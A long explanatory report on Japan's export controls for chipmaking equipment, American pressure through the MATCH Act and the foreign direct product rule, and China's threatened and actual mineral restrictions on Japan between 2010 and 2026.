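# Japan's hesitation over tighter chip equipment controls and its fear of Chinese retaliation

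## Japan's export rules for chipmaking equipment and what Washington asks beyond them

Companies in Japan, the United States and the Netherlands make most of the world's chipmaking equipment, the machines that deposit, pattern, etch, clean and inspect the layers of a chip. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted what its own firms may sell to Chinese chip factories, and it has pressed the other two countries to do the same. Japan's controls cover many of the same machines but leave its companies more freedom than their American rivals. Japanese officials and companies have warned that China could respond to stricter controls by withholding minerals or acting against Japanese firms.

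### The machines and the minerals

Chips are made on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines lay a film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto the coating through a stencil (the photomask), etch away whatever the coating leaves exposed, then clean and inspect the surface. A chip factory, or fab, repeats this cycle dozens of times. Errors of a few nanometres can ruin a chip, so fabs rely on equipment suppliers for calibration, spare parts and repairs long after buying the machines.

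Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, sells machines for most of these steps except lithography, the projection of the pattern. Nikon and Canon make lithography machines. Screen Holdings specialises in cleaning, Lasertec in inspecting photomasks, and Advantest in testing chips. Their main foreign competitors are ASML of the Netherlands, which dominates lithography, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

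The processors that train and run AI models need very small transistors and fast stacked memory, and making both requires the most precise chipmaking tools. Chinese toolmakers cannot yet replace all of them. Chinese demand is large, and chipmaking equipment is Japan's second-largest export to China, according to an endorsement by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026).

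Japan, in turn, depends on China for critical minerals, whose supply China dominates. Gallium goes into radio-frequency chips, power electronics and LEDs, and germanium goes into optical fibre and infrared lenses. Graphite forms the negative electrode of lithium-ion batteries. The rare earths, a group of seventeen metals, go into lasers, coatings and strong magnets, including those in electric car motors.

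### From the American controls to Japan's 23 items

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them. The equipment controls centred on fabs making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres and below, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. The department also barred American citizens and residents from supporting such fabs without a licence.

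American toolmakers objected that Japanese and Dutch competitors would take the orders. Officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on restricting equipment exports in Washington in late January 2023. Because they did not publish its terms, nobody outside those governments can check Japan's later rules against what Japan promised.

METI, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, published a draft rule on 31 March 2023. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune gave the American controls of October 2022 as the rule's background. METI's minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, was less direct. According to *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary by the Japanese export-control association CISTEC, he said the rule was meant to prevent military use of advanced chips and to supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees common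 export lists. Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so it was unlikely to add new controls of this kind to its list. Nishimura also said METI had taken account of other countries' latest controls on chipmaking equipment. METI issued the final rule on 23 May, and it took effect on 23 July 2023.

The rule added 23 items to the list of goods that need an export licence: three for cleaning, eleven for deposition, one for heat treatment, four for lithography, three for etching and one for inspection. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* explains that METI defined the items by a specific technology or by performance beyond a set threshold, and that the controls apply to all destinations. The rule's text does not mention China.

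The type of licence an exporter needs depends on the destination. METI accepts blanket licences, which cover many shipments, for 42 countries and regions. For about 160 others, including China, an exporter needs an individual licence for each export. This falls well short of a ban. METI can approve a shipment to a Chinese fab, refuse it or take a long time to decide, and it can become stricter or more lenient without changing the published rule.

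METI has amended the list several times since. The first revision took effect on 8 September 2024. METI's slides for exporters, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024), explain that it adjusted the thresholds for the 23 items in light of other countries' controls and to secure a "level playing field". The revision also added scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips, quantum computers, and technology for gate-all-around transistors, the design that the most advanced chips use.

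The next round of controls came on 3 April 2025 and took effect on 28 May. METI added certain chip-testing equipment, photomasks, annealing machines (which heat wafers) and tools that lower error rates in lithography. Bloomberg Law's *China Vows to Respond to Japan's Chips Export Controls* (2025) reported these additions and Beijing's promise of "necessary measures". Counts of the new items vary. China's Ministry of Commerce, MOFCOM, objected to more than ten semiconductor-related items. The Japanese press commonly gives a figure of 21, which also covers quantum computing, according to Hamamoto's *Japan's 2025 Advanced Semiconductor Export Control Amendment and All-Destination Licensing* (2026). METI's slides, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), use the broader label "important and emerging" items and include clarifications to nuclear entries, so 21 is a poor measure of how many chipmaking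 tools Japan newly controlled.

Two more changes followed, neither aimed chiefly at chip tools. According to a chronology by the compliance firm TIMEWELL, Japan overhauled its supplementary controls on 9 October 2025. These can require a licence even for unlisted goods if they might serve a military purpose. On 14 February 2026, Japan added three items to the list, none of them chipmaking machines. METI's *外為法関連の制度改正について* (2025) identifies them as peptide synthesisers, certain metal powders, and modules with reprogrammable logic. Hamamoto's review of the amendments, current to November 2026, lists no later ones.

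### Where the Japanese and American rules differ

Japan's export control list has moved closer to the American one since 2023. The two governments now differ more over how to treat particular customers and the machines those customers already own than over what to list.

| | Japan | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Items that METI defines by technology or performance, for all destinations | Listed tools for China, plus much broader curbs on supplies to advanced fabs |
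| Licensing policy | Individual licences for China; METI decides case by case | Presumption of denial for listed tools going to advanced Chinese-owned fabs |
| Named Chinese firms | None in the equipment rule; a separate End User List can trigger a licence application | Entity List, which includes Huawei, SMIC and YMTC |
| Servicing | Allowed in Chinese fabs | Barred for American toolmakers at restricted fabs |

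A presumption of denial means officials refuse an application unless there is a special reason to approve it. The Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive controlled American goods only under licence, so a machine that is not on any list of controlled tools can still need a licence if the buyer is SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Japan's nearest equivalent, the End User List, is weaker. It is a reference for exporters on foreign organisations that may be linked to missiles or weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that it is not an embargo list, though exporters must generally apply for a licence to deal with an organisation on it.

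Servicing may be the most consequential gap between Japan's rules and Washington's requests. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that Japan and the Netherlands let their companies service equipment in Chinese fabs even when they would no longer allow its sale. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to do such work. Controls on new sales let fabs keep the machines they already have, and China bought heavily before the controls tightened. Those machines would gradually lose precision without parts and engineers, so a servicing ban would also affect equipment sold in past years. It would require Japanese suppliers to stop serving customers under contract, which is more visible than declining new orders.

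### How Washington could bypass Tokyo

The United States does not strictly need Japan's consent to restrict sales of Japanese chipmaking equipment. American export rules normally cover goods that leave American territory, but the foreign direct product rule extends them to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. In 2020 the Commerce Department used a version of this rule against Huawei, and the chipmaker TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders even though TSMC's factories were in Taiwan.

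An etching machine that a Japanese company designs and assembles in Japan can fall under American jurisdiction if American software or technology directly produced it, or if such technology produced a major component of the plant that built it. Washington can also claim jurisdiction because of the machine's parts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the House committee version of the MATCH Act, would cover foreign equipment with any controlled American content above "zero percent". It would also cover equipment containing a chip that officials presume to be the product of American software or tools. Nearly every chip is designed or made with one or the other, so a single controller board could bring the whole machine under American jurisdiction.

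A Japanese firm that ignored such a rule would risk American penalties and the loss of American components. Washington extended the rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024 but has so far exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

### The terms of the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would require the Commerce Department to apply American controls to an ally's chipmaking equipment if the ally did not adopt equivalent controls by a deadline. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim announced a Senate counterpart the same day. American agencies would first identify the fabs that warrant restriction and the "chokepoint" equipment that China cannot make at comparable quality and volume, and would then ask allies to match the American controls. The bill does not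 name Japan, but Japan plainly fits its definition of an "allied supplier country", which is one that makes chokepoint equipment and is not itself a country of concern.

The Senate sponsors gave allies 150 days to align their controls. The original House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), set the same deadline, with one possible extension of 90 days. The House committee version allows 240 days and an extension of 60. Both House texts allow the extension only if the ally is already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards full alignment. Japan's 23-item rule took effect about 177 days after the January 2023 understanding. At that pace, Japan would miss the 150-day deadline but meet the 240-day one.

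The bill changed considerably within its first three weeks. The original House text covered all immersion lithography machines using deep ultraviolet light, cryogenic etching tools, cobalt deposition tools and the equipment that makes vertical connections through silicon. It also set a policy of denial for servicing at restricted fabs. After manufacturers in the United States and abroad protested, along with allied governments, Baumgartner offered a narrower substitute. According to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026), the countrywide curb on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make, was among the provisions dropped. The curb on immersion lithography stayed. Nikon makes these machines too, though press coverage treats the curb as ASML's problem.

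The committee version of the bill keeps a softer restriction on servicing. It requires a licence for servicing at restricted fabs, but Reuters reported that applications would no longer face a policy of denial. The bill's wording is less clear. One reporting clause would have agencies certify that a presumption of denial applies to exports. The next would have them certify that servicing applications "are reviewed under the same standard", which a strict official could read as the same presumption. The bill defines servicing broadly, to include remote troubleshooting, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance practice.

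The substitute is still demanding for Japan. It calls for allies to presume denial for exports of practically any equipment containing American technology, including old models, to restricted fabs. Those include advanced fabs in China generally, facilities of SMIC and of the memory makers CXMT and YMTC that American controls already restrict, and facilities of Chinese toolmakers. Fabs in China that foreign companies already own and run are exempt, unless the owner's parent is based in a country of concern. Tokyo could not satisfy the bill by adopting the right rule and then approving most applications. Washington could lift its controls once an ally had aligned, but it would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own, and the text expressly includes "licensing administration policies or practices" in that assessment. METI's discretion over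 individual licences, the most flexible part of the Japanese system, would therefore come under American review.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026, according to the market research firm TrendForce. The bill's supporters then looked for a faster route than separate votes in each chamber and decided to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips in a package of amendments to the defence bill.

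The Dutch government has publicly fought the manoeuvre. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in late November that getting the bill out of the defence legislation was the "main priority", according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). That effort had not succeeded by early December. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) described his approval as the last that lawmakers needed to attach three export-control bills to the defence legislation.

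Two days later the MATCH Act was still not law. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report of 5 December, says Congress was working to fold it into the defence bill, with a final vote due before the year-end recess. It lists Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon among the companies under pressure. Both this report and Xinhua's give the deadline as 150 days, which suggests that Congress is leaning towards the Senate's shorter period, though the final text could still change. According to a European official cited by 葉, the White House has told the EU that the initiative belongs to Congress alone.

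## What officials and companies said, and how it shaped Tokyo's bargaining

Japanese officials have explained their reluctance mainly to foreign reporters, usually on condition of anonymity. Reuters quoted some of them in *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China* on 24 July 2023, the day after the 23-item rule took effect. A METI official spoke of "an odd discomfort" with the American approach, saying that a government can control an item without naming a country and that Japan cannot sanction a country unless it is involved in a conflict. Another government official said that Japan was not applying a presumption of denial and would allow exports whenever possible.

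The remaining source, whom Reuters called a "Japanese industry official", said Tokyo worried that targeting China would provoke damaging retaliation, such as a ban on Japanese electric cars. The official saw no advantage in making China lose face. On this account, singling China out was as risky as withholding the machines, and carmakers were likely to be hurt.

METI's minister at the time, Yasutoshi Nishimura, was blander in public. In March 2023 he told reporters that China was only one of 160 countries and regions under the new controls and that Japan was not following the United States. A month earlier, a journalist had noted that China took 33% of Japanese toolmakers' overseas sales and asked him whether joining the American effort would harm Japan's interests. He answered that companies had reported no significant direct impact from the American rules, according to METI's *Press Conference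 by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), but he did not say what Japanese rules might cost them. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2023) described Japan and the Netherlands as seeking a middle road between China and the United States after months of American lobbying.

Two state-backed Chinese organisations protested before the Japanese rule was final. The China Semiconductor Industry Association urged Tokyo not to "abuse export control measures" and warned of "resolute countermeasures", according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade called the rule discriminatory.

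MOFCOM took a similar tone over later controls. In April 2025 it promised "necessary measures" and urged Japan to correct its "wrongdoing", Bloomberg Law reported. MNI's *China Pushes Back Against Japan's Semiconductor Threat* reported the same promise over planned Japanese restrictions. Neither report mentions a specific penalty. When MOFCOM used the phrase "necessary measures" against Washington in December 2024, China banned exports of dual-use items to American military users within a day. The wording therefore doesn't show whether action will follow.

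### Threats and offers in 2024

By the summer of 2024, American negotiators were asking Japan and the Netherlands to match the original American controls fully, above all by stopping Tokyo Electron and ASML from repairing restricted machines already in China. They were also asking both governments to match planned American measures on high-bandwidth memory (the fast stacked memory in AI processors), additional chipmaking tools and particular Chinese companies.

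In *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls*, Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki (2024) reported for Bloomberg on 2 September that senior Chinese officials, in recent meetings with their Japanese counterparts, had repeatedly threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. The reporters attributed this to "people familiar with the matter", whose nationalities they did not give.

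The same people said Toyota had privately warned officials in Tokyo that China could retaliate by cutting off critical minerals that carmakers need. The report does not attribute that specific threat to the Chinese officials. China had done something similar in 2010, when it suspended rare earth exports to Japan. Toyota also had a stake in chip policy because it had invested in the chip campus that TSMC was building in Kumamoto. One source said this involvement made Toyota's concerns a major consideration for Japanese officials, alongside those of Tokyo Electron.

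Senior American officials responded by working with Japan on a plan to secure supplies of critical minerals. They also warned Tokyo that the United States could use the foreign direct product rule to impose its own controls on Japanese machines. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States preferred a diplomatic solution but would not rule out using the rule. The official also played down the coming departure of Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, saying that Tokyo had built agreement on the policy across its government.

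American toolmakers and some Democrats in Congress were pressing the Biden administration to get its allies to join the controls. On 13 August, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla urged the Commerce Department to use "all forms of leverage available" on allies, and said they would support tariffs on competing tools if necessary.

Nobody confirmed the Chinese threat on the record. METI did not immediately comment, and Tokyo Electron declined to. A Toyota spokesperson said the company was always considering the best ways to procure minerals and other supplies it needed. China's foreign ministry said it opposed attempts to politicise normal trade and draw other countries into a technology blockade.

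Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that the two governments were nearing a deal despite alarm in Tokyo about Chinese retaliation against Japanese companies, according to a Reuters summary in the Malay Mail on 17 September. TrendForce's *US and Japan on the Verge of Deal to Restrict Chip Technology* (2024) adds that sources in both capitals expected a breakthrough. A Japanese official, however, called the situation delicate because China might retaliate. The two governments were also discussing how to limit the effects of any retaliation.

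Asia Financial's *Japan Nears China Chip Curbs Deal*, the fullest summary of the report, quotes one person familiar with the talks who called the American approach "straight strong-arming". Another said that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Ambassador Rahm Emanuel were playing "bad cop, very bad cop". Tokyo was irritated that Washington was demanding help against China while trying to block Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel on national security grounds. Japanese companies expected China to withhold minerals such as gallium and graphite.

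### The December 2024 exemption

The Biden administration published its new controls on 2 December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) applied the foreign direct product rule to certain chipmaking tools but exempted Japan and the Netherlands. According to *US tightens curbs on China's access to AI memory, chip tools*, a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore, during months of negotiation American officials had floated applying the controls to Tokyo Electron and ASML but had not pursued the idea. A senior official said the exemption let countries that could impose comparable controls do so themselves.

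*Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (The Asia Group, a consulting firm, 2024) described this as an exchange, with new Japanese and Dutch controls to follow within weeks. Japan took longer. *Japan plans to curb exports of chips and quantum-computing tech* (Negishi, 2025) reported that Japan had drafted additions to its list by 1 February 2025. METI issued them in April. The order of events fits a bargain, but neither government has published one.

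Japan's exemption from the new American rule had limited value. Most of the tools the rule covered were already on the Japanese and Dutch lists, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*. Tokyo kept METI's authority over exports from Japan, but CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes that the rule could still apply to tools that Japanese companies exported from factories in other countries.

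It is less clear what Washington required in return. CSIS quotes a clause in the rule under which an ally's controls count as equivalent only if the ally lists the same item and "applies the same license review policy". In 2023 a Japanese official had told Reuters that Japan would not presume denial of license applications. Either METI had since become stricter in practice or Washington settled for less. *What Is the MATCH Act?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It reports that the bureau justified exempting Japan and 32 other countries on the grounds that they belong to multilateral control regimes and have the legal authority to control key tools. A country can meet that standard without refusing any applications.

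### The omission of CXMT

The Commerce Department also added 140 organisations to the Entity List that day, but left out CXMT, a Chinese memory maker it had considered listing. On 9 December DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, cited sources in China's supply chain as saying that Japan had played a "crucial role" in keeping CXMT off the list. Silicon UK's *US Exempted China DRAM Makers From Controls 'Under Pressure From Japan'* cites a report giving a possible motive: Tokyo Electron was a major supplier to CXMT.

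CSIS called the DIGITIMES report unconfirmed but thought it possible that Tokyo had told Washington it would keep licensing sales to CXMT even if the United States listed the company. CSIS's own explanation was that CXMT had reportedly raised its capacity from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, and that the equipment industry found its orders too attractive to give up. The American companies Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA also wanted those orders, and had argued for months that unilateral restrictions on Chinese fabs would hurt them.

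Japan's influence is therefore plausible, but there is little evidence of how much it mattered. Sources in the Chinese supply chain would not normally have first-hand knowledge of talks between Tokyo and Washington. The department also spared Shenzhen Pengjin, a Chinese toolmaker it had considered listing, and nobody has reported that Japan objected to listing it.

Investors expected lighter restrictions to benefit Japanese toolmakers. When Bloomberg reported in late November that CXMT would be left off the list, shares of Tokyo Electron rose as much as 10% and those of Kokusai Electric, which makes deposition machines, as much as 23%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Japan's Chip Shares Climb on Hopes of Lighter US Curbs on China* (2024).

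### What the companies argued

Some large Japanese technology companies questioned whether the controls would work. In late 2022 Sony's chief technology officer, Hiroaki Kitano, told the Financial Times that he was unsure of their long-term effect on Chinese AI. NEC's chief executive, Takayuki Morita, said they might slow China for a time but would not change the overall trend. *Japan and the Netherlands just picked sides in the U.S.-China cold war* (Carpenter, 2022) described this as last-minute lobbying of Japanese officials. Neither man mentioned retaliation in the remarks the article quotes.

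Tokyo Electron has been calm in public. In July 2023, it and Kokusai Electric both told Reuters that they expected Japan's controls to have a limited effect on their business. Tokyo Electron's chief executive, Toshiki Kawai, dismissed worries about Chinese competitors in June 2025 and predicted that the company would widen its lead, according to Bloomberg's *Tokyo Electron Shrugs Off Fears of Chinese Rivals Catching Up* (2025). That December, its finance head, Hiroshi Kawamoto, told the newspaper Nikkei that tools for advanced chips would make up nearly 40% of sales by fiscal 2026, enough to offset the decline in China, according to TrendForce's summary of the interview, *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025).

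The company made these statements largely for investors, whom a listed company has reason to reassure. It may have been gloomier in private with officials. Bloomberg's 2024 report shows that officials in Tokyo took the company's concerns seriously, but does not specify what the company asked for.

A *Lobbying Report* (2026), filed in Washington and signed on 20 July, covers the work of Tokyo Electron's American subsidiary. It lists export controls first among its issues, which also include tariffs, workforce development and American chip subsidies. The subsidiary's two lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the Commerce Department and the National Security Council. The filing does not mention the MATCH Act or the position the lobbyists took. Japan has no comparable public register of lobbying.

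The industry's trade body, the Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan, has been even less visible. In December 2022 it held a briefing on the American rules, where Yoshihide Ito of the law firm Mayer Brown explained the new controls, the penalties and how to comply. The association publishes sales forecasts but does not appear to have issued a policy statement on the controls.

### Silence on the MATCH Act

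Neither the Japanese government nor Tokyo Electron appears to have taken a public position on the MATCH Act by early December 2026. European governments have been far more outspoken. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objections at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that allies must agree on controls and not impose them on one another. Zeiss, a German supplier to ASML, also criticised the American measures.

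Hamamoto points out that the House committee version lists removing existing licence exemptions among the options if allies do not align. Japan could then lose the exemptions it secured in December 2024.

Tokyo is generally willing to protest publicly. In June 2026 METI's minister, Ryosei Akazawa, called Chinese export controls aimed solely at Japan "completely unacceptable" and said that slow permits and long customs inspections had affected Japanese companies, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). The MATCH Act is harder for Tokyo to comment on, because opposing the bill would annoy Washington and supporting it would annoy Beijing. Saying nothing also leaves room for a private deal.

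In *Semiconductors and the US-Japan Standoff*, Hamamoto (2026) expects the Japanese government to coordinate closely with Washington while presenting any tightening as Japan's own security judgement. That would match its conduct in 2023. But Hamamoto runs a company that sells export-control software and quotes no official in support of the prediction.

### How far fear of retaliation explains the stance

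Japanese legal practice best explains the wording of the rules. If Japan controls items rather than sanctioning countries, except in a conflict, METI had to write a rule for all destinations. The practice does not explain METI's willingness to approve exports, because METI could refuse nearly every application to export to an advanced Chinese fab without mentioning China in the rule. It already treats destinations differently when it issues licences, and its End User List names foreign organisations.

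Lost sales better explain that willingness and Tokyo's reluctance to restrict servicing. China supplied nearly half of Tokyo Electron's revenue in mid-2024. If the DIGITIMES report is right, sales also explain the effort to protect CXMT.

Japan's commercial interests and its wish to control its own licensing also help explain why it sought, in the 2024 talks, to exempt its companies from the American rule. CSIS suggested that South Korea might be content to remain under the rule because it would then seem to run less risk of Chinese retaliation. If retaliation had been Japan's only concern, it might have made the same choice and let Washington take the blame.

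Fear of Chinese retaliation explains Toyota's warning and why American and Japanese officials spent time on a plan for mineral supplies. The other motives, including protecting sales of chipmaking equipment, explain neither. Toyota doesn't make the equipment and would lose nothing directly if Tokyo Electron lost an order.

Fear of Chinese retaliation limited Japan's controls but did not stop them. Japan tightened its list in 2023, 2024 and 2025 despite Chinese warnings, and the 2024 revision took effect six days after Bloomberg reported the threats. Japan held back on restricting servicing and on naming Chinese companies. Beijing would readily notice both steps, and the reported threat expressly covered servicing. Both would also cost Japanese toolmakers a lot of business, so it is hard to separate fear of retaliation from commercial motives.

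The more vulnerable Japan appeared, the more help it could request from Washington and the more time it could take. The United States offered help with minerals and granted the exemption. Japanese officials therefore had a reason to describe the danger vividly to reporters whose work American officials read. Their fear could still have been sincere, since a government that truly expected retaliation would also ask its ally for protection.

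The American sources had interests too. By describing a deal as close, they could put pressure on Tokyo and reassure American toolmakers. Some anonymous claims have proved accurate. Days before the Entity List came out, for example, Bloomberg's sources correctly said that CXMT would not be on it. But that was a decision made in Washington, and being right about it doesn't show that such sources understood motives in Tokyo. The reports from 2023 and 2024 are good evidence that officials and companies voiced a fear of retaliation, but weaker evidence of how much that fear influenced ministers' decisions. No government has published a record of the meetings at which Chinese officials reportedly made their threats, so outsiders cannot tell how specific the threats were or whether the officials mentioned minerals.

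## What China has done to Japanese supplies and companies

China has twice singled out Japan for mineral restrictions, in 2010 after a collision at sea and since late 2025 after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan. Its responses to chip controls, by contrast, applied either to every country or to the United States alone.

| Date | Measure | Beijing's stated reason | Preceding event | Effect on supplies to Japan |
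| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2010 | Rare earth stoppage, with no published order | None; Beijing denied a ban | Japan's arrest of a Chinese trawler captain | Some companies reported delays or stoppages for about two months |
| 1 August 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium, all destinations | National security | American, Japanese and Dutch chip controls | Chinese exports to all countries paused, then resumed under licence |
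| 1 December 2023 | Export licences for certain graphite, all destinations | National security | Tighter American chip controls | No lasting stoppage |
| 4 April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths, all destinations | National security and non-proliferation | American tariffs | Magnet shortages; Suzuki halted Swift production |
| 6 January 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports that could aid Japan's military | Takaichi's remarks; national security | Takaichi's remarks | Several minerals fell to zero or nearly so |
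| 24 February and 29 June 2026 | Control and watch lists, each adding 20 Japanese entities on both dates | Japan's "remilitarisation" and nuclear ambitions | The same dispute | Hard to separate from the January ban |
| 8 September 2026 | Provisional anti-dumping deposits on dichlorosilane | Harm to Chinese producers | The same dispute | None directly; the measure affects a Japanese export |

### The 2010 rare earth stoppage

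On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese patrol boats near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain. Beijing threatened "severe countermeasures", and some Japanese businesses then reported that their rare earth supplies had slowed or stopped, according to *China and Japan aren't talking. Will their rare earth trade go quiet?* (Wong, 2026). Beijing denied imposing a ban.

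Later studies have questioned how complete the stoppage was. In *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013), Alastair Iain Johnston examined import figures from Japanese ports and found no uniform fall after the collision. China had also cut its rare earth export quota for all countries that July, two months before the collision, so some of the shortage would have occurred anyway.

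Rare earth prices rose steeply until mid-2011 and then fell back. Eugene Gholz, in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014), attributed the fall to manufacturers using less of the metals, mines outside China increasing output, and some Chinese exporters getting around the quotas. Japan invested $250 million in the Australian producer Lynas in 2011, according to CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*. Building a new supply chain took much longer than the price spike lasted. The trading house Sojitz, Lynas's Japanese partner, began importing dysprosium and terbium from Malaysia only in October 2025.

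### Gallium, germanium and graphite

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and customs administration announced on 3 July 2023 that exports of gallium and germanium would need a licence from 1 August. Chinese exporters apply through the ministry's provincial offices. According to Winston & Strawn's *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023), the application must include the sales contract, a technical description of the goods, details of the exporter and importer, and a certificate stating who will use the goods and for what. MOFCOM reviews it, with other agencies if necessary, and refers cases with a major effect on national security to the State Council, China's cabinet. Customs officers check the licence before they release the shipment.

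China's licensing system for gallium and germanium exports lets officials delay a sale without refusing it, for example by asking for more information about the buyer. A Japanese company may have to reveal its customers to get its metal. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August 2023, when exporters were waiting for licences. Shipments resumed that autumn.

Many observers read the controls as a reply to Japan because Beijing announced them 20 days before Japan's 23-item rule took effect. The controls covered two metals that chipmakers use and, like Japan's rule, required licences for listed items without naming a country.

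The evidence better supports reading Beijing's measure as a response to chip controls by the United States and its allies than as a reply to Japan alone. The Netherlands had published its equipment controls on 30 June, three days before Beijing's announcement, and Washington was leading the effort. The law firm Winston & Strawn wrote that the measure "appears calculated to respond" to the allied controls.

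Beijing also announced export licensing for certain high-purity and natural flake graphite on 20 October 2023, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The rule took effect on 1 December. Japanese battery makers needed the material, although Japan had not changed its own chip controls in the days before the announcement.

China retaliated most directly for chip controls on 3 December 2024, the day after Washington announced new ones. Beijing banned dual-use exports to American military users and generally prohibited exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also threatened to hold foreign companies liable if they passed on Chinese material in breach of these bans. A Japanese company could still buy Chinese gallium, but reselling it to an American customer became risky.

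### The rare earth controls of April 2025

On 4 April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets containing some of them. CSIS treats these rare earth controls as a response to the sweeping tariffs President Donald Trump had announced on 2 April. METI had also issued new chip controls on 3 April, and MOFCOM had promised to respond, so the timing could be mistaken for retaliation against Japan. This coincidence is also a good reason not to infer too much from the dates in 2023.

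The Chinese restrictions arose from a dispute between Washington and Beijing, but they also hurt Japan. Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift car in late May and resumed full production in mid-June. CSIS attributes the halt to the restrictions and says Nissan also reported disruption. Carmakers in Europe and the United States had similar problems. The dispute did more visible damage to Japanese industry than any of Japan's own chip controls had.

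China expanded its rare earth controls in October 2025, then suspended the expansion under a deal between Trump and President Xi Jinping. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licensing requirements remain in force.

### The ban of January 2026

In November 2025 Takaichi told Japan's parliament that Japan could deploy its forces if a Chinese attack on Taiwan threatened Japan's existence. Beijing demanded a retraction and advised Chinese citizens not to travel to Japan (Ganglani, 2026, *Why Xi's brief APEC handshake with Takaichi reflects a frozen China-Japan relationship*). Takaichi refused to retract the remarks.

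On 6 January 2026 MOFCOM banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users and for military purposes or any other use that would strengthen Japan's military. The ban took effect immediately, with no transition period, according to Crowell & Moring's *China Announces New Export Controls Targeting Japan* (2026). China Daily reported that a MOFCOM spokesperson cited Takaichi's remarks and called them "extremely egregious".

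The last category in the ban is very broad. China's dual-use list contains more than 1,000 items, according to a Reuters report cited in *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses* (Chavez, 2026). Many Japanese manufacturers supply both civilian and military customers, so a Chinese official could plausibly object to the sale of magnets or metal powder to almost any of them. Japan's foreign ministry called the ban "unacceptable and deeply regrettable". Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said the next day that the ban's effect on industry was still unclear.

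Restrictions seem to have begun before the legal order. *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, says China last exported dysprosium or terbium to Japan in October 2025. *FT* (Наумова, 2026), a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting, says China had effectively blocked yttrium exports to Japan by November. As in 2010, exporters and officials could stop shipments without a published ban.

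### The entity lists

MOFCOM then named particular organisations, putting 20 on a control list and 20 on a watch list on 24 February and adding 20 more to each on 29 June. The control list bars Chinese exporters from sending the listed organisations any dual-use item. It also bars people outside China from passing them dual-use items of Chinese origin, so a trading company in Singapore could not legally supply them instead. MOFCOM's June order (商务部, 2026) lets exporters apply for permission in special circumstances.

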